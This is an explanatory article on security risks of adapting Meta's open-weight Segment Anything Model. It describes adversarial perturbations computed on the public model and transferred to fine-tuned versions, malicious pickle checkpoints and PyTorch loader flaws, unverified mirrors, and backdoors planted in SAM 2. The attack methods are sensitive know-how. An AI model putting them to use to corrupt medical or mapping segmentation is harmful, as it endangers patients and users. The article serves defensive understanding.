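# Security risks of building on the Segment Anything Model, an image segmentation model with public weights

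## What SAM is and how other systems are built from it

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is a computer vision model that outlines objects in images. Meta released it in April 2023 and published its weights, the several hundred million numbers that determine how it behaves. A model has open weights if anyone can download and run it, whatever its licence permits. Most hospitals and app makers could not train such a model themselves (Meta's main training run used 256 GPUs), so they download Meta's weights and adapt them to a narrower task, such as finding organs in CT scans. The public model is called the base model, and a model made from it for a particular task is called an adapted model.

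The convenience of adapting SAM comes with a security risk. Someone who wants an adapted model to fail can download SAM, look for altered images that make it fail, and try them on the adapted model, which may have inherited the same weakness. How serious the risk is depends on how SAM works, which of its parts remain after adaptation, and what an attacker can compute from a public copy.

### From a click to a mask

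In an article on laboratory imaging, Meta (2026) defines segmentation as identifying the distinct structures in an image and drawing precise boundaries around them. The result for one object is a mask, a grid with one cell per pixel, containing 1 if the pixel belongs to the object and 0 if it does not. SAM produces a mask from an image and a prompt, which can be a point, a box or a rough mask indicating which object to outline. The original SAM does not name the object, so clicking on a dog returns a mask of the dog but not the label "dog".

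Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023), in *Segment Anything*, built the model from three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into numerical features, a prompt encoder turns the prompt into numbers of a matching kind, and a mask decoder combines them:

mask = decoder(encoder(image), prompt encoder(prompt))

A user might give SAM a photograph of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels that shows a man in a shirt, and click once on the shirt. SAM scales the photograph until its longer side measures 1,024 pixels, then pads the shorter side to make a square. The image encoder is a vision transformer, a neural network that cuts an image into patches, in this case 16 by 16 pixels each, and relates the patches to one another. It outputs a 64 by 64 grid with 256 numbers at each position, about a million numbers in all. The encoder runs once per image and doesn't need a click.

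The prompt encoder turns the click into a list of 256 numbers by adding a code for the click's position to a learned code for "foreground". Clicks that mark what the mask should leave out get a separate "background" code. Each of the mask decoder's two layers updates the click's numbers and the image features using information from each other. The decoder then enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 positions and multiplies the features at each position by a list of numbers specific to the mask. Positions where the result is above zero count as inside the object, and software scales the grid back up to the size of the photograph.

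A user who clicks on a shirt could mean the shirt or the man wearing it. SAM therefore returns three candidate masks for a single click, which often correspond to a whole, a part and a subpart. SAM also estimates how well each mask overlaps the real object, and an application can keep the mask with the highest estimate.

The image encoder does most of SAM's computation. According to Mintun and colleagues, the mask decoder needs less than 1% as much, and once the encoder has computed an image's features, a web browser can turn a new click into a mask in about 50 milliseconds. Every mask for that image depends on the same features, so an attacker who corrupts them can spoil masks for clicks that nobody has made yet. Developers also tend to keep the encoder when they build on SAM. *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the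 standard practice as fine-tuning the image encoder (training it further on the developer's own images) and training the small prompt encoder and mask decoder from scratch.

### The versions so far

Meta trained the original SAM (2023) on 1.1 billion masks over 11 million images and published it in three sizes, ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H, named after their encoders. SAM 2 (2024) extended prompting to video. A user marks an object in one frame, and the model follows it through the rest using a memory of features from earlier frames. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, November 2025) added text prompts, so the phrase "yellow school bus" returns a separate mask for every matching bus, instead of the single object a click returns. SAM 3 keeps the tracking design and memory of SAM 2 but takes its image encoder from a different Meta model, the Perception Encoder, so it is not a further-trained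 version of the original SAM. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (27 March 2026) is a drop-in replacement for SAM 3 that tracks up to 16 objects in one pass. It doubles the speed on videos with a moderate number of objects, from 16 to 32 frames per second on one H100 GPU. It was still the latest version in early December 2026.

### Four ways of building on SAM

Meta reports that SAM 3 performs poorly on specialist terms such as "platelet", especially in medical and scientific images, but adapts quickly when developers fine-tune it on small amounts of annotated data. Meta supplies code for fine-tuning.

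The easiest way to build on SAM is to leave it unchanged and put other software around it. *Segment Anything* proposed combining SAM with a detector that draws boxes around cats to make a system that outlines cats. *Grounded SAM* (2024), from the International Digital Economy Academy, applied this idea to give the original SAM text prompts almost two years before SAM 3. The detector Grounding DINO takes a phrase and draws a box around each matching object, and SAM turns each box into a mask. The combination reached a mean average precision of 48.7 on the Segmentation in the Wild benchmark without training on its images. Both models have open weights, so an attacker can rebuild the whole pipeline on their own hardware. If a company substituted a private detector, its copy of SAM would still be identical to the public one.

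Developers who need more than that can add adapters, which are small trainable layers inserted among the encoder's existing ones. A typical adapter compresses the features into fewer numbers, transforms them, expands them and adds the result to the existing features. Training changes the adapters but not the encoder's original weights. Two of the adapted models that Xia and colleagues attacked work this way, one for finding shadows and one for finding camouflaged objects. Both combine the ViT-H encoder and adapters with a fully retrained decoder.

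Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights too, but corrects the existing weight matrices instead of inserting layers. Where the base model multiplies by a matrix W, the adapted model multiplies by W + BA, with B tall and thin and A short and wide. A typical W in the ViT-B encoder measures 768 by 768 and holds 589,824 numbers. At rank 4, B has four columns and A has four rows, so together they hold 6,144 numbers, about 1% as many. The medical model that Xia and colleagues tested, which outlines organs in abdominal CT scans, uses LoRA on a ViT-B encoder, again with a fully retrained decoder. A developer can add BA into W before installing the model. Almost every number in the matrix may then differ from the public file, although the matrix still equals the public one plus BA.

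Full fine-tuning starts from the public weights and lets training change all of them. It takes more memory than the lighter methods, usually needs more labelled data, and can erase abilities that the base model had. The finished weights are the developer's own, but an attacker still knows where training began, and a short, cautious training run may leave the weights close to that starting point.

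| Way of building | Weights that stay public | Weights that become private |
|---|---|---|
| SAM unchanged in a larger system | All of SAM | None in SAM; possibly a detector or other part around it |
| Adapter layers | The image encoder's original weights | The adapters, and any retrained prompt encoder or mask decoder |
| LoRA | The image encoder's original weights | The matrices A and B, and any retrained prompt encoder or mask decoder |
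| Retraining all parameters | Only the starting values | All finished weights |

The right-hand column applies only if the developer keeps the adapted model in-house, and some developers publish theirs. Meta's *SAM 3.1* page on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, showed 79,176 downloads in a month and listed 12 fine-tuned versions. Publishing a fine-tuned version gives attackers the weights that would otherwise be private, in addition to SAM's public ones.

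In SYNAPS-I, five US national laboratories use SAM 3 to analyse X-ray and neutron images. The team fine-tuned SAM 3 and Meta's vision model DINOv3 on data from the laboratories' own instruments, and runs both on 300 A100 GPUs at national supercomputing centres. In a study of drought in grapevines, the system labels each time step in 15 minutes, a task that used to take experts a month. The laboratories keep unpublished data and models on government systems, which Meta says open weights make possible. Outsiders therefore cannot easily access the adapted model, but they can download its base model.

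Meta's *Reimagining Independence* (2026) describes a University of Pittsburgh robotic wheelchair project that uses SAM to label training images. A lighter detector, RF-DETR, learns from those labels and supplies the chair's perception. RF-DETR contains none of SAM's weights, so SAM's errors could reach it only through bad labels. The team also plans to use SAM 3.1. Meta also reports that a University of Pennsylvania team building triage robots for disaster scenes ran SAM 2 on data that a drone and a ground robot gathered in a 2024 exercise.

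### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In images, the alteration is called a perturbation, a small amount added to or subtracted from each pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and the perturbation budget limits how much each one can change. Under a budget of 8/255, a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. That is a change of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction, which people often don't notice.

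The attacker wants the perturbation that does the most damage within the budget. Damage needs a measure, the loss L, which could be the mismatch between the mask for the clean image and the mask for the altered one. With x for the image, f for the model, δ for the perturbation and ε for the budget, the attacker's problem is:

maximise L(f(x), f(x + δ)), where no value in δ exceeds ε in size

Trying out perturbations at random would take forever. The gradient of the loss is the shortcut: for each pixel value, it is the rate at which the loss rises as that value rises. A signed-gradient step keeps only the sign. It adds a fixed amount wherever the gradient is positive and subtracts the same amount wherever the gradient is negative. Here is one step of 2/255 on three pixel values, with invented gradients:

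| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value before | 120 | 64 | 254 |
| Gradient | +0.004 | −0.0001 | +0.002 |
| Signed step | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Value after | 122 | 62 | 255 |

Pixel C stops at 255 because no higher value exists. Pixel B moves as far as pixel A, although its gradient is forty times smaller. The budget limits each pixel separately, so an attacker gains nothing by leaving any of it unused. The loss rises by roughly 2 × 0.004 + 2 × 0.0001 + 1 × 0.002 = 0.0102. This increase is tiny, but a colour image at SAM's input size has more than three million pixel values, and the step changes nearly all of them in the direction that raises the loss. Random noise of the same strength would raise the loss at some pixels and lower it at others, so most of the effect would cancel out.

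The attacker then computes a new gradient on the altered image and takes another step. If a step would take a pixel value outside the budget, the attack sets that value to the limit. With a budget of 8/255 and a gradient that stays positive, pixel A reaches 128 after four steps and remains there. Xia and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 10/255. A loss that compares the model's output with its output on the clean image gives no direction at the start, when the two are equal, so attackers commonly begin from a little random noise or a perturbation prepared beforehand.

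An attacker can target SAM without using masks or prompts, by altering an image so that the image encoder's features for it are as far as possible from those for the clean image. This requires only the encoder, so the attacker doesn't need to know which decoder or prompts the adapted model uses.

Computing a gradient exactly requires the model's weights. An attacker who has them has white-box access, which anyone can have to the base model because its weights are public. An attacker without the weights has black-box access. One black-box method is to send the target altered images and learn from the outputs, but Xia and colleagues note that this takes thousands of queries, which makes it slow and easy to notice. The alternative is a transfer attack, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate, a model to which they have white-box access, and uses it unchanged on the target.

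The attack's success then depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Most earlier work on transfer attacks assumed that the attacker knew the target's task and had similar training data, and so could train a good surrogate. Both assumptions are doubtful for a private medical model. But if the target was fine-tuned from SAM, the attacker can use the public SAM as a surrogate without training it. SAM is an imperfect surrogate because fine-tuning changes the gradients, so the step that most harms SAM may do less harm to the fine-tuned model. Measuring the difference requires testing the fine-tuned model.

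### The scores

Researchers report an attack's effect as a change in a score, but the scores differ in scale and in whether a higher value is better. The same example can illustrate several of them. In an image of 1,000 pixels, the true object covers 100. The model marks 100 pixels, 80 of which lie on the object. It has therefore missed 20 object pixels, wrongly marked 20 background pixels, and correctly left 880 background pixels unmarked.

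The Dice score is twice the overlap between the true and predicted masks divided by their combined size. If each mask covers 100 pixels and they share 80, Dice is 2 × 80 / (100 + 100) = 0.80. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the overlap by the area that either mask covers, which here gives 80 / 120 = 0.67. Both scores run from 0 to 1, often written as 0 to 100, and a successful attack lowers them. IoU is lower than Dice for any partial overlap, so a Dice score from one study can't be compared directly with an IoU score from another. As a guide to normal performance, Carion and colleagues measured average IoU across 37 datasets. After one click, it was 58.5 for the largest SAM, 66.4 for SAM 2.1 (an update of SAM 2) and 66.1 for SAM 3. After five clicks, all three were above 82.

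Balanced error rate (BER) averages the share of object pixels missed and the share of background pixels wrongly marked. In the example it is (20/100 + 20/900) / 2, or 11.1%. A successful attack raises BER. A model that marks nothing gets 50%, since it misses the whole object but makes no mistakes on the background, so a score near 50% means the output is nearly useless. BER is most common in shadow detection. Xia and colleagues spell out the abbreviation as "bit error rate", a term from telecommunications.

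The structure measure, written Sα, is common in work on camouflaged objects. It averages two scores, one comparing object and background as wholes and the other comparing the image region by region, so scores of 0.90 and 0.80 give 0.85. Higher is better, but if the object fills a tenth of the picture, a completely blank mask still scores at least 0.45, because correctly labelled background counts toward the score. Papers often also report mean absolute error, the average difference per pixel between the predicted and true masks, and Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point on one outline lies from the other outline. Both rise when an attack succeeds.

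Average precision (AP) is used when a model must find objects as well as outline them. A predicted mask counts as correct if its IoU with a true object passes a threshold, such as 0.5. The evaluator ranks the predictions by the model's confidence and goes down the list, calculating precision, the share of predictions so far that are correct, each time a new object is found. AP is the average of these values. Suppose an image contains two objects and the ranked predictions are right, wrong, right. Precision is 1/1 at the first object and 2/3 at the second, so AP is 0.83. Benchmarks usually also average AP over categories and several IoU thresholds, but the exact method varies.

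SAM 3 needed a score of its own, because a text prompt can name something that is not in the picture. Carion and colleagues call it classification-gated F1, or cgF1:

cgF1 = 100 × pmF1 × IL_MCC

pmF1 measures how well the model finds and outlines objects in images that contain the concept. It is an F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of objects found. IL_MCC, the image-level Matthews correlation coefficient, measures how well the model judges whether the concept is present at all. A value of 1 means it is always right, 0 means it does no better than chance, and −1 means it is always wrong. Only predictions with a confidence above 0.5 count. In one test, SAM 3 had a pmF1 of 0.659 and an IL_MCC of 0.82, which gives a cgF1 of 100 × 0.659 × 0.82 = 54.0, compared with 72.8 for human annotators. Because cgF1 multiplies the two factors, an attack that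 reduced the model's judgments of presence to chance could bring the score down to zero without distorting any object's outline.

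## Who could attack an adapted model, and what they would need

A threat model describes the attacker that a system should withstand. An adapted SAM needs one because its security depends on who is attacking. A hospital's model may be safe from a stranger on the internet but vulnerable to an employee who can edit the scan archive. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that a threat model should state the attacker's goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy, and should cover the whole system around the model.

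The usual labels "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse. Apruzzese and colleagues compared definitions from published papers and found that a white-box attacker has the training data under one definition but not under another, and that one "black-box" attacker owns models trained for the same task as the target. Someone attacking an adapted SAM may have all the base model's weights but none of the new decoder's, so it is clearer to list what the attacker has.

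### What the attacker knows

The list should cover the base model, the adaptation method, the task, the training data and the prompt. An attacker who knows the base model knows which file to download as a surrogate, and one who also knows the adaptation method can estimate how much the encoder's weights may have changed from that file. An attacker who knows the task can tell which failures would do harm. They could train a closer surrogate if they had similar training data, and they can concentrate on one mask if they know the prompt.

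Developers themselves reveal some of the information an attacker would need. Meta's case studies name organisations that build on SAM, and research groups usually publish their base model and adaptation method along with their results. Private training data and a user's future clicks are harder to learn, but attackers soon found methods that don't require them.

*Attack-SAM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, May 2023) described an early attack, a month after SAM's release. The attack computes the perturbation through the whole model, including the mask decoder. To erase a mask, an attacker has to push the decoder's output below zero at each of the mask's pixels. Zhang and colleagues aimed for −10, a typical value for background. Their loss, ClipMSE, squares the distance between each pixel's output and −10 but ignores pixels that are already lower. For pixels at 6, −4 and −15, the squared distances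 are 256, 36 and 25, and ClipMSE replaces the 25 with 0. An ordinary squared error would also push the third pixel back up to −10, which doesn't help erase the mask.

With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten steps, the average IoU between the masks before and after the attack fell from 1.0 to 0.0487. With the ordinary squared error, it fell to 0.1639.

Those figures assume that the attacker knows where the user will click. When Zhang and colleagues computed the perturbation for one point and then clicked somewhere else, the IoU fell only to 0.4234. Computing it for 100 points at once lowered the IoU to 0.1247, and using 400 points lowered it to 0.0971. More computation could therefore compensate for not knowing the prompt, but the attacker still needed the victim's weights. A perturbation computed on an ordinary image classifier removed only some of SAM's masks. *A Comprehensive Survey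 on Segment Anything Model for Vision and Beyond* (2023) therefore described SAM as "relatively robust" to attackers with limited knowledge. That description fits the classifier experiment, but the experiment did not test a surrogate model that shares SAM's encoder.

Later in 2023, Zheng, Zhang and Hao tried a harder attack in *Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, which was to make SAM respond to a click on one image with the mask from a second image. A higher overlap with the second image's mask means a more successful attack. They began with the *Attack-SAM* approach and computed the perturbation for 100 click positions. The overlap was 57.57% at those positions and 47.03% at new ones. Using more positions improved the attack on new clicks, but different positions also required conflicting changes to the perturbation.

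They then left out the decoder and looked for a perturbation that made the encoder's features for the first image match its features for the second. The overlap rose to 75.71%, without any prompt in the computation. The decoder gets the picture only as features, so matching features give matching masks:

if encoder(x + δ) ≈ encoder(target), then decoder(encoder(x + δ), prompt) ≈ decoder(encoder(target), prompt), for any prompt

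In principle, the same holds for a private decoder trained on top of the public encoder. Adapters and LoRA change the features, so they match the public encoder's less closely.

The attack weakens much more when the encoder is different. Zheng and colleagues computed perturbations on the smallest SAM, ViT-B, and used them on the two larger sizes. Even with a refinement to improve transfer, the overlap was only 30.92% on ViT-L and 26.58% on ViT-H. Some of that overlap is probably chance, since both masks tend to surround the same click, and a badly tuned version of the attack still scored about 14% and 13%. An attacker who knows which size a developer chose therefore has an advantage, but one who doesn't know can download all three and prepare a perturbation for each.

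In 2024, Xia and colleagues attacked adapted models without knowing their tasks or having their training data. By August 2026, Wang, Zhang and Yang had computed a single perturbation on the public SAM 3 that works across many images and text prompts (*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*). However, *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) reports that existing attacks usually target one type of prompt and lose much of their effect when the user switches to another, such as from clicks to text.

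### Querying the victim or using a surrogate

How much an attacker learns by querying an adapted model depends on what the system returns. In a score-based query attack, the system returns confidence values, and the attacker keeps the changes to the image that lower them. In a decision-based attack, the system returns only its final answer, so each call reveals less. Both attacks take thousands of calls because the attacker has to estimate the gradient by trial and error.

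Laboratory results can make black-box attacks look easier than they are. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent studies claimed success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but finds the attacks less effective against real cloud services. The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing.

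A transfer attack needs no test calls to the victim model, so the victim's logs contain only one ordinary-looking image. Limiting the number of requests can therefore stop a query attack but not a transfer attack. However, the attacker gets no feedback, so they can't tell whether a perturbation that works on public SAM also works on the adapted model unless they can make at least a few calls to check.

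### What the attacker can change

An attacker could alter the image file, the physical scene or the model's checkpoint. Altering the checkpoint lets them plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that a chosen trigger activates. After that, they only need to get the trigger into an image the model processes.

An attacker who edits the image file can control every pixel, but they have to reach the file after the camera records it and before the encoder processes it. Any resizing or compression between the edit and the encoder can weaken the perturbation. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) cautions that image quality and preprocessing may change the attack's effect in practice. With video, altering one frame may be enough. In *Distractors are the Real Enemy* (2026), Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues altered only the frame in which the user marks the object, and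 SAM 2's memory carried the error into later, unaltered frames.

An attacker who can change the scene doesn't need to break into any system. They might put a printed pattern on a vehicle and wait for a camera to photograph it. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a printed or projected attack on SAM itself, so the evidence comes from other models.

A digital attack can lose much of its strength when printed. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches cut the average confidence of the object detector YOLOv3 from 0.96 to 0.55, but with the same patches printed and placed in the scene, it was 0.88. Attacks on aerial images are also limited by resolution. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) worked out that at 5.6 cm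 per pixel, a 2-metre decal on a vehicle roof is only about 36 pixels wide, so a pattern 256 cells across loses most of its detail.

Their printed decals had no detectable effect. But the test could rule out only success rates above 0.133, and their simulation had given 0.121, so the attack may have worked about as well as predicted without their noticing. An earlier drone test was clearer. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) reports no frames in which printed patches on a Jeep and along its route worked as intended. However, Shrestha and colleagues cite a study in which patches on and near cars did fool an overhead detector.

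Printed attacks on segmentation can work in at least some conditions. *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) showed that a printed patch could make a segmentation model label a cylinder as a cube, based on photographs of ten arrangements of objects from ten angles each. Some physical attacks don't need a computed pattern. In *Not What You Asked For* (2026), the attacker prints a sticker with the name of the object that a household robot is looking for, and the robot's vision system mistakes whatever carries the sticker for that object.

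### What the attacker wants

An attacker's simplest goal is to make a mask disappear, but Zhang and colleagues also caused other failures. By raising the decoder's output values instead of lowering them, they made one click return the whole image as a single mask. They also moved masks to new positions, replaced a dog's outline with a circle or a square, and gave a dog the outline of a cow from another photograph. Attacks that aimed for a specific mask were less reliable than attacks that removed one. When they tried to replace a dog's mask with the outline of a person's legs, the legs appeared but part of the dog remained.

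A person can easily notice a mask that is empty or fills the image, but is more likely to miss a plausibly shaped mask in the wrong place or an error confined to one part of the picture. The region-level attack from 2024 makes SAM fail inside an area the attacker selects. An attacker could use this to hide one tumour or one road while leaving the rest of the output looking normal.

### Two cases

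A threat model for a hospital's CT segmentation model would differ from one for a service that extracts roads from satellite images. The entries below are plausible starting points that a developer would need to check against their own system.

| | Hospital CT model | Road-mapping service |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Named in a publication or the supplier's documents | Named in a publication or on the product page |
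| Training data | Private patient scans | Often public images and maps |
| Prompt | None, or a box drawn by a clinician | Often none |
| Image under attack | Private | Often on sale or free to view |
| Calls to the model | Staff only | Possibly anyone with an account |
| Harmful result | A missing tumour, or an organ outlined too large | A missing road, or one that does not exist |

In the hospital, the CT scanner turns its measurements into image slices and saves them in an archive. Other software then fetches the slices, converts them to ordinary pixel values and passes them to the model. A printed patch has no obvious use inside the scanner, but an intruder or a dishonest employee could alter pixels in the archive, on the network or on the machine that does the conversion. Someone could also alter scans from another clinic before patients bring them in, without breaking into the hospital's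 systems.

Attackers who edit the original scan also have to account for how software converts it to an image. CT values span several thousand units, and software typically maps a narrower window onto the range from 0 to 255. If the window is 400 units wide, a perturbation of 8/255 corresponds to about 12.5 units in the original file. If the attacker guesses the window wrongly, the perturbation will be too strong or too weak, or the conversion will cut part of it off.

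An attacker with enough access to alter a scan could also delete it or swap two patients' files, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Adding a perturbation is worth the extra trouble only if the attacker wants the scan to look normal to the people who open it. Even then, a clinician who checks the model's outlines would notice if the model had missed the liver, but might not notice a tumour outlined slightly too small.

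The road-mapping service gets its images from a provider that corrects them, joins them and cuts them into tiles. An attacker could alter pixels in the provider's storage or in the service's own store of downloaded tiles. If the service also accepts aerial photographs from its users, the attacker can upload an altered one. An attacker can often buy or view the same satellite image the service will process, and so may be able to prepare the perturbation in advance. They would still have to get the altered image into the service.

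An attacker could, in theory, change the scene itself. In an image with 30 cm pixels, though, a 2-metre decal is less than seven pixels wide, so a detailed pattern would have to cover a much larger area. An attacker with that much material could cover the road instead, without needing a pattern.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In both cases, attackers have easier ways to cause harm, which is the main objection to research on adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computation. They then obtained data from a cybersecurity company whose phishing detector had given uncertain results for some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They examined a small set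 of the rest and found tricks that phishers have used for decades. They argue that attackers choose the working method that takes the fewest resources, and that defenders should focus on the most likely threats.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same case for systems that detect network intrusions, partly by arguing that real attackers cannot get the gradients of a deployed model. This argument is weaker for adapted SAMs, because anyone can compute gradients on the base model with little computing power. Wang and colleagues used 100 training images and one workstation GPU to create their SAM 3 perturbation.

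The lack of recorded incidents is also weaker evidence than it seems. Apruzzese and colleagues searched before SAM's release, so their findings can't show whether anyone has attacked a SAM-based system. None of the SAM attack studies described above reports such an incident. But a successful perturbation leaves a normal-looking image and what looks like an ordinary mistake, so a hospital that found a bad outline would have little reason to suspect an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in their slides, where they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)."

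The best counterexample is an attack on Gmail. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied Magika, a Google model that identifies file types. Gmail used Magika to decide which malware scanner should inspect an attachment, and the public version had the same weights as the one in Gmail. Using gradients from the public copy, the researchers could make Magika misidentify files in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes, without breaking the files. With Gmail's permission, they then altered a malicious PDF, removed its ".pdf" extension and successfully sent it through Gmail to another account of their own. Google has since changed its production model. Computing gradients took less effort here because Magika was easier to fool than the specialised scanners behind it.

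Gmail was an unusually good target because anyone can send it an attachment without breaking in, and because Nasr and colleagues had the production model's exact weights. Changing 10 bytes worked 90% of the time with the exact weights, but 35% of the time when they attacked a copy they had retrained from a different random start. Success rose when they computed the changes on several retrained copies at once. The SAM-based system most like Gmail would be a service that accepts images from strangers and runs the public encoder unchanged. A hospital model with a fine-tuned encoder and a closed archive is a much harder target, mainly because the attacker has to get into the archive first.

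## Checking the downloaded weights for tampering

If a hospital downloads a model that an attacker has tampered with, the attacker may not need to break into the hospital's systems. The file that stores a model's weights, called a checkpoint, can do harm in two unrelated ways. It may contain malicious code that runs when the file is opened, or it may open normally but hold weights with a backdoor that a trigger in an image activates. A scan for malicious code doesn't detect backdoors, so developers have to check for both.

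### Files that run code

SAM runs on PyTorch, a software library for neural networks. PyTorch checkpoints usually end in .pt or .pth and rely on pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. To restore a model, Python follows these instructions in order, with steps such as creating a dictionary, rebuilding a matrix and storing it under a given name.

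An instruction in a checkpoint file can call almost any function on the computer. A genuine checkpoint calls functions that rebuild matrices, but a malicious one can call `os.system`, which passes a command to the operating system. The command runs while the file is loading, before the model has processed any images, and the model may work normally afterwards.

Attackers have used this method on Hugging Face, the site where Meta publishes SAM 3. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake copy of a language model, uploaded on 27 March 2026. Loading it connected the victim's computer to the attacker's server and let the attacker run commands with the victim's privileges. On a hospital workstation, those privileges could include access to the scan archive.

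Five weeks later, *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described two files named as LoRA weights, which developers often share instead of a whole model. When loaded in a controlled environment, the files surveyed the computer, opened sensitive files, collected environment variables (which often contain passwords) and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged them as unsafe, but anyone could still download them. *From .pth to p0wned*, by the security company Rapid7, also reports malicious PyTorch files on the site. Rapid7 calls their contents "backdoors", meaning programs that let an intruder into a computer rather than faults in a model's weights. None of these three cases involved SAM.

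PyTorch's restricted loading mode, `weights_only=True`, is meant to reject any function outside an approved list, but it has failed twice. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier, a checkpoint could run code even in this mode. The flaw has a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The official advisory, available as OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6*, notes that PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe, so careful users were relying on it.

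PyTorch 2.6.0 fixed that flaw, but researchers found another, which OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) gives a severity of 8.8. The restricted loader did not properly check some instructions or verify that the amount of data in a file matched the amount declared. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856*, in any version before 2.10.0 a malicious checkpoint could therefore corrupt memory and possibly run code.

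A developer can therefore meet SAM 3's requirements and still be exposed. The installation instructions from Carion and colleagues require PyTorch 2.7 or higher, but the command they supply installs 2.10.0, which has both fixes. A developer who already has 2.7 and keeps it has only the first fix. The Linux distribution Debian's entry for the second flaw, *CVE-2026-24747*, also lists its packaged PyTorch versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0 as vulnerable.

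Hugging Face scans uploads for suspicious pickle instructions, but scanners can miss them. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable 'pickles'* reports that the security company ReversingLabs found at least two malicious models that had evaded detection. According to SC Media, the files were not in PyTorch's usual compression format, and a flaw in the scanner, Picklescan, stopped it from examining them properly. Hugging Face has since disabled both models.

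The safetensors format avoids the problem by leaving out instructions. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists each matrix's name, number type, shape and position in the file, and the rest is raw numbers, which the loader copies into memory. This protects only against code hidden in the weights file. A model's page may also offer Python scripts, which can run any code.

Converting a pickle checkpoint to safetensors removes its executable instructions, but someone has to load the original to convert it. They should use a machine with no passwords, patient data or network connection. Conversion also copies every weight unchanged, so any backdoor in the original weights will remain in the safetensors version.

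### Copies of SAM 3 outside Meta's page

Meta requires users to request access and log in before downloading SAM 3, and it rejects some requests. One user posted *request rejected* on the model's Hugging Face page and asked for a review. Other accounts offer copies without these requirements. There is no evidence that any of the copies described here is malicious, but a familiar model name is not enough to identify a file.

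Comfy-Org's copy of SAM 3.1, repackaged for the image-generation program ComfyUI, had 153,890 downloads in a month, according to its page. Æmotion Studio mirrors SAM 3.1 so that other software can download the model automatically, without each user accepting Meta's terms. People who use that software may never see who supplied the weights.

The best way to check a file that should be an exact copy is to compare its hash with the original's. A SHA-256 hash is a string of 64 characters computed from every byte of a file, and changing even one weight produces a different string. The file 1038lab uploaded in *sam3 / sam3.pt* has a hash that starts with 9999e234. Majidfida, in *Upload sam3.pt*, added a file with the same hash to another account. The two files are identical, but both could be copies of the same altered file. Someone with access to Meta's page would have to compare them with Meta's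 own `sam3.pt` to know whether they are genuine.

Both upload pages also show the label "verified". On Hugging Face, this refers to the signature on an upload and helps confirm which account made the change. It doesn't mean that anyone has compared the file with Meta's.

An automatic hash check has a similar limitation. Cubert's *SAM 3 (Segment Anything with Concepts) checkpoint (mirror)*, which states that the company is not affiliated with Meta, offers a download tool that verifies the file's hash. This check can catch a damaged download or a file that someone replaced after Cubert recorded the hash, but not a problem that was already in the file at that point.

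Comparing hashes can't verify a converted copy of the weights, because even a perfect conversion changes the file's bytes and therefore its hash. Æmotion Studio's *SAM3* includes the short program that converted Meta's .pt file to safetensors. Meta's page also has a safetensors version, but its matrices have different names, so the two safetensors files don't match either.

Comfy-Org's version stores each weight in 16 bits, which changes the weights' values as well as the file. chfm's *sam3.1* is a duplicate of Comfy-Org's version, so anyone who downloads it is relying on two accounts besides Meta's.

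Someone who has Meta's original weights can still check a converted copy by matching up the matrix names and comparing the numbers in each matrix. For a 16-bit copy, they can round Meta's weights to 16 bits in the same way and look for any differences, which is stricter than accepting values that are close. The comparison is more useful for a system that somebody else has already built on a copy, since a person building a new system could just use Meta's original.

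### Backdoors in SAM 2

Two recent studies planted backdoors in SAM 2, but with different assumptions about the attacker. The first, *Backdoor Attacks on Prompt-Driven Video Segmentation Foundation Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), assumes an attacker who downloads a public model, retrains it and publishes the result. The attack, BadVSFM, requires a set of videos with masks, but no access to the victim's data or computers. When the trigger appears in a frame, the model returns an empty mask for the object the user has selected.

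The researchers first tried a standard backdoor method, adding a coloured patch to some training frames and pairing those frames with empty masks. The attack barely worked. When users clicked on an object, the model returned an empty mask for 3.5% of frames with the patch, compared with 2.1% for an untampered model. Training had changed the image encoder in much the same way for frames with and without the patch, so the encoder never learned to tell them apart.

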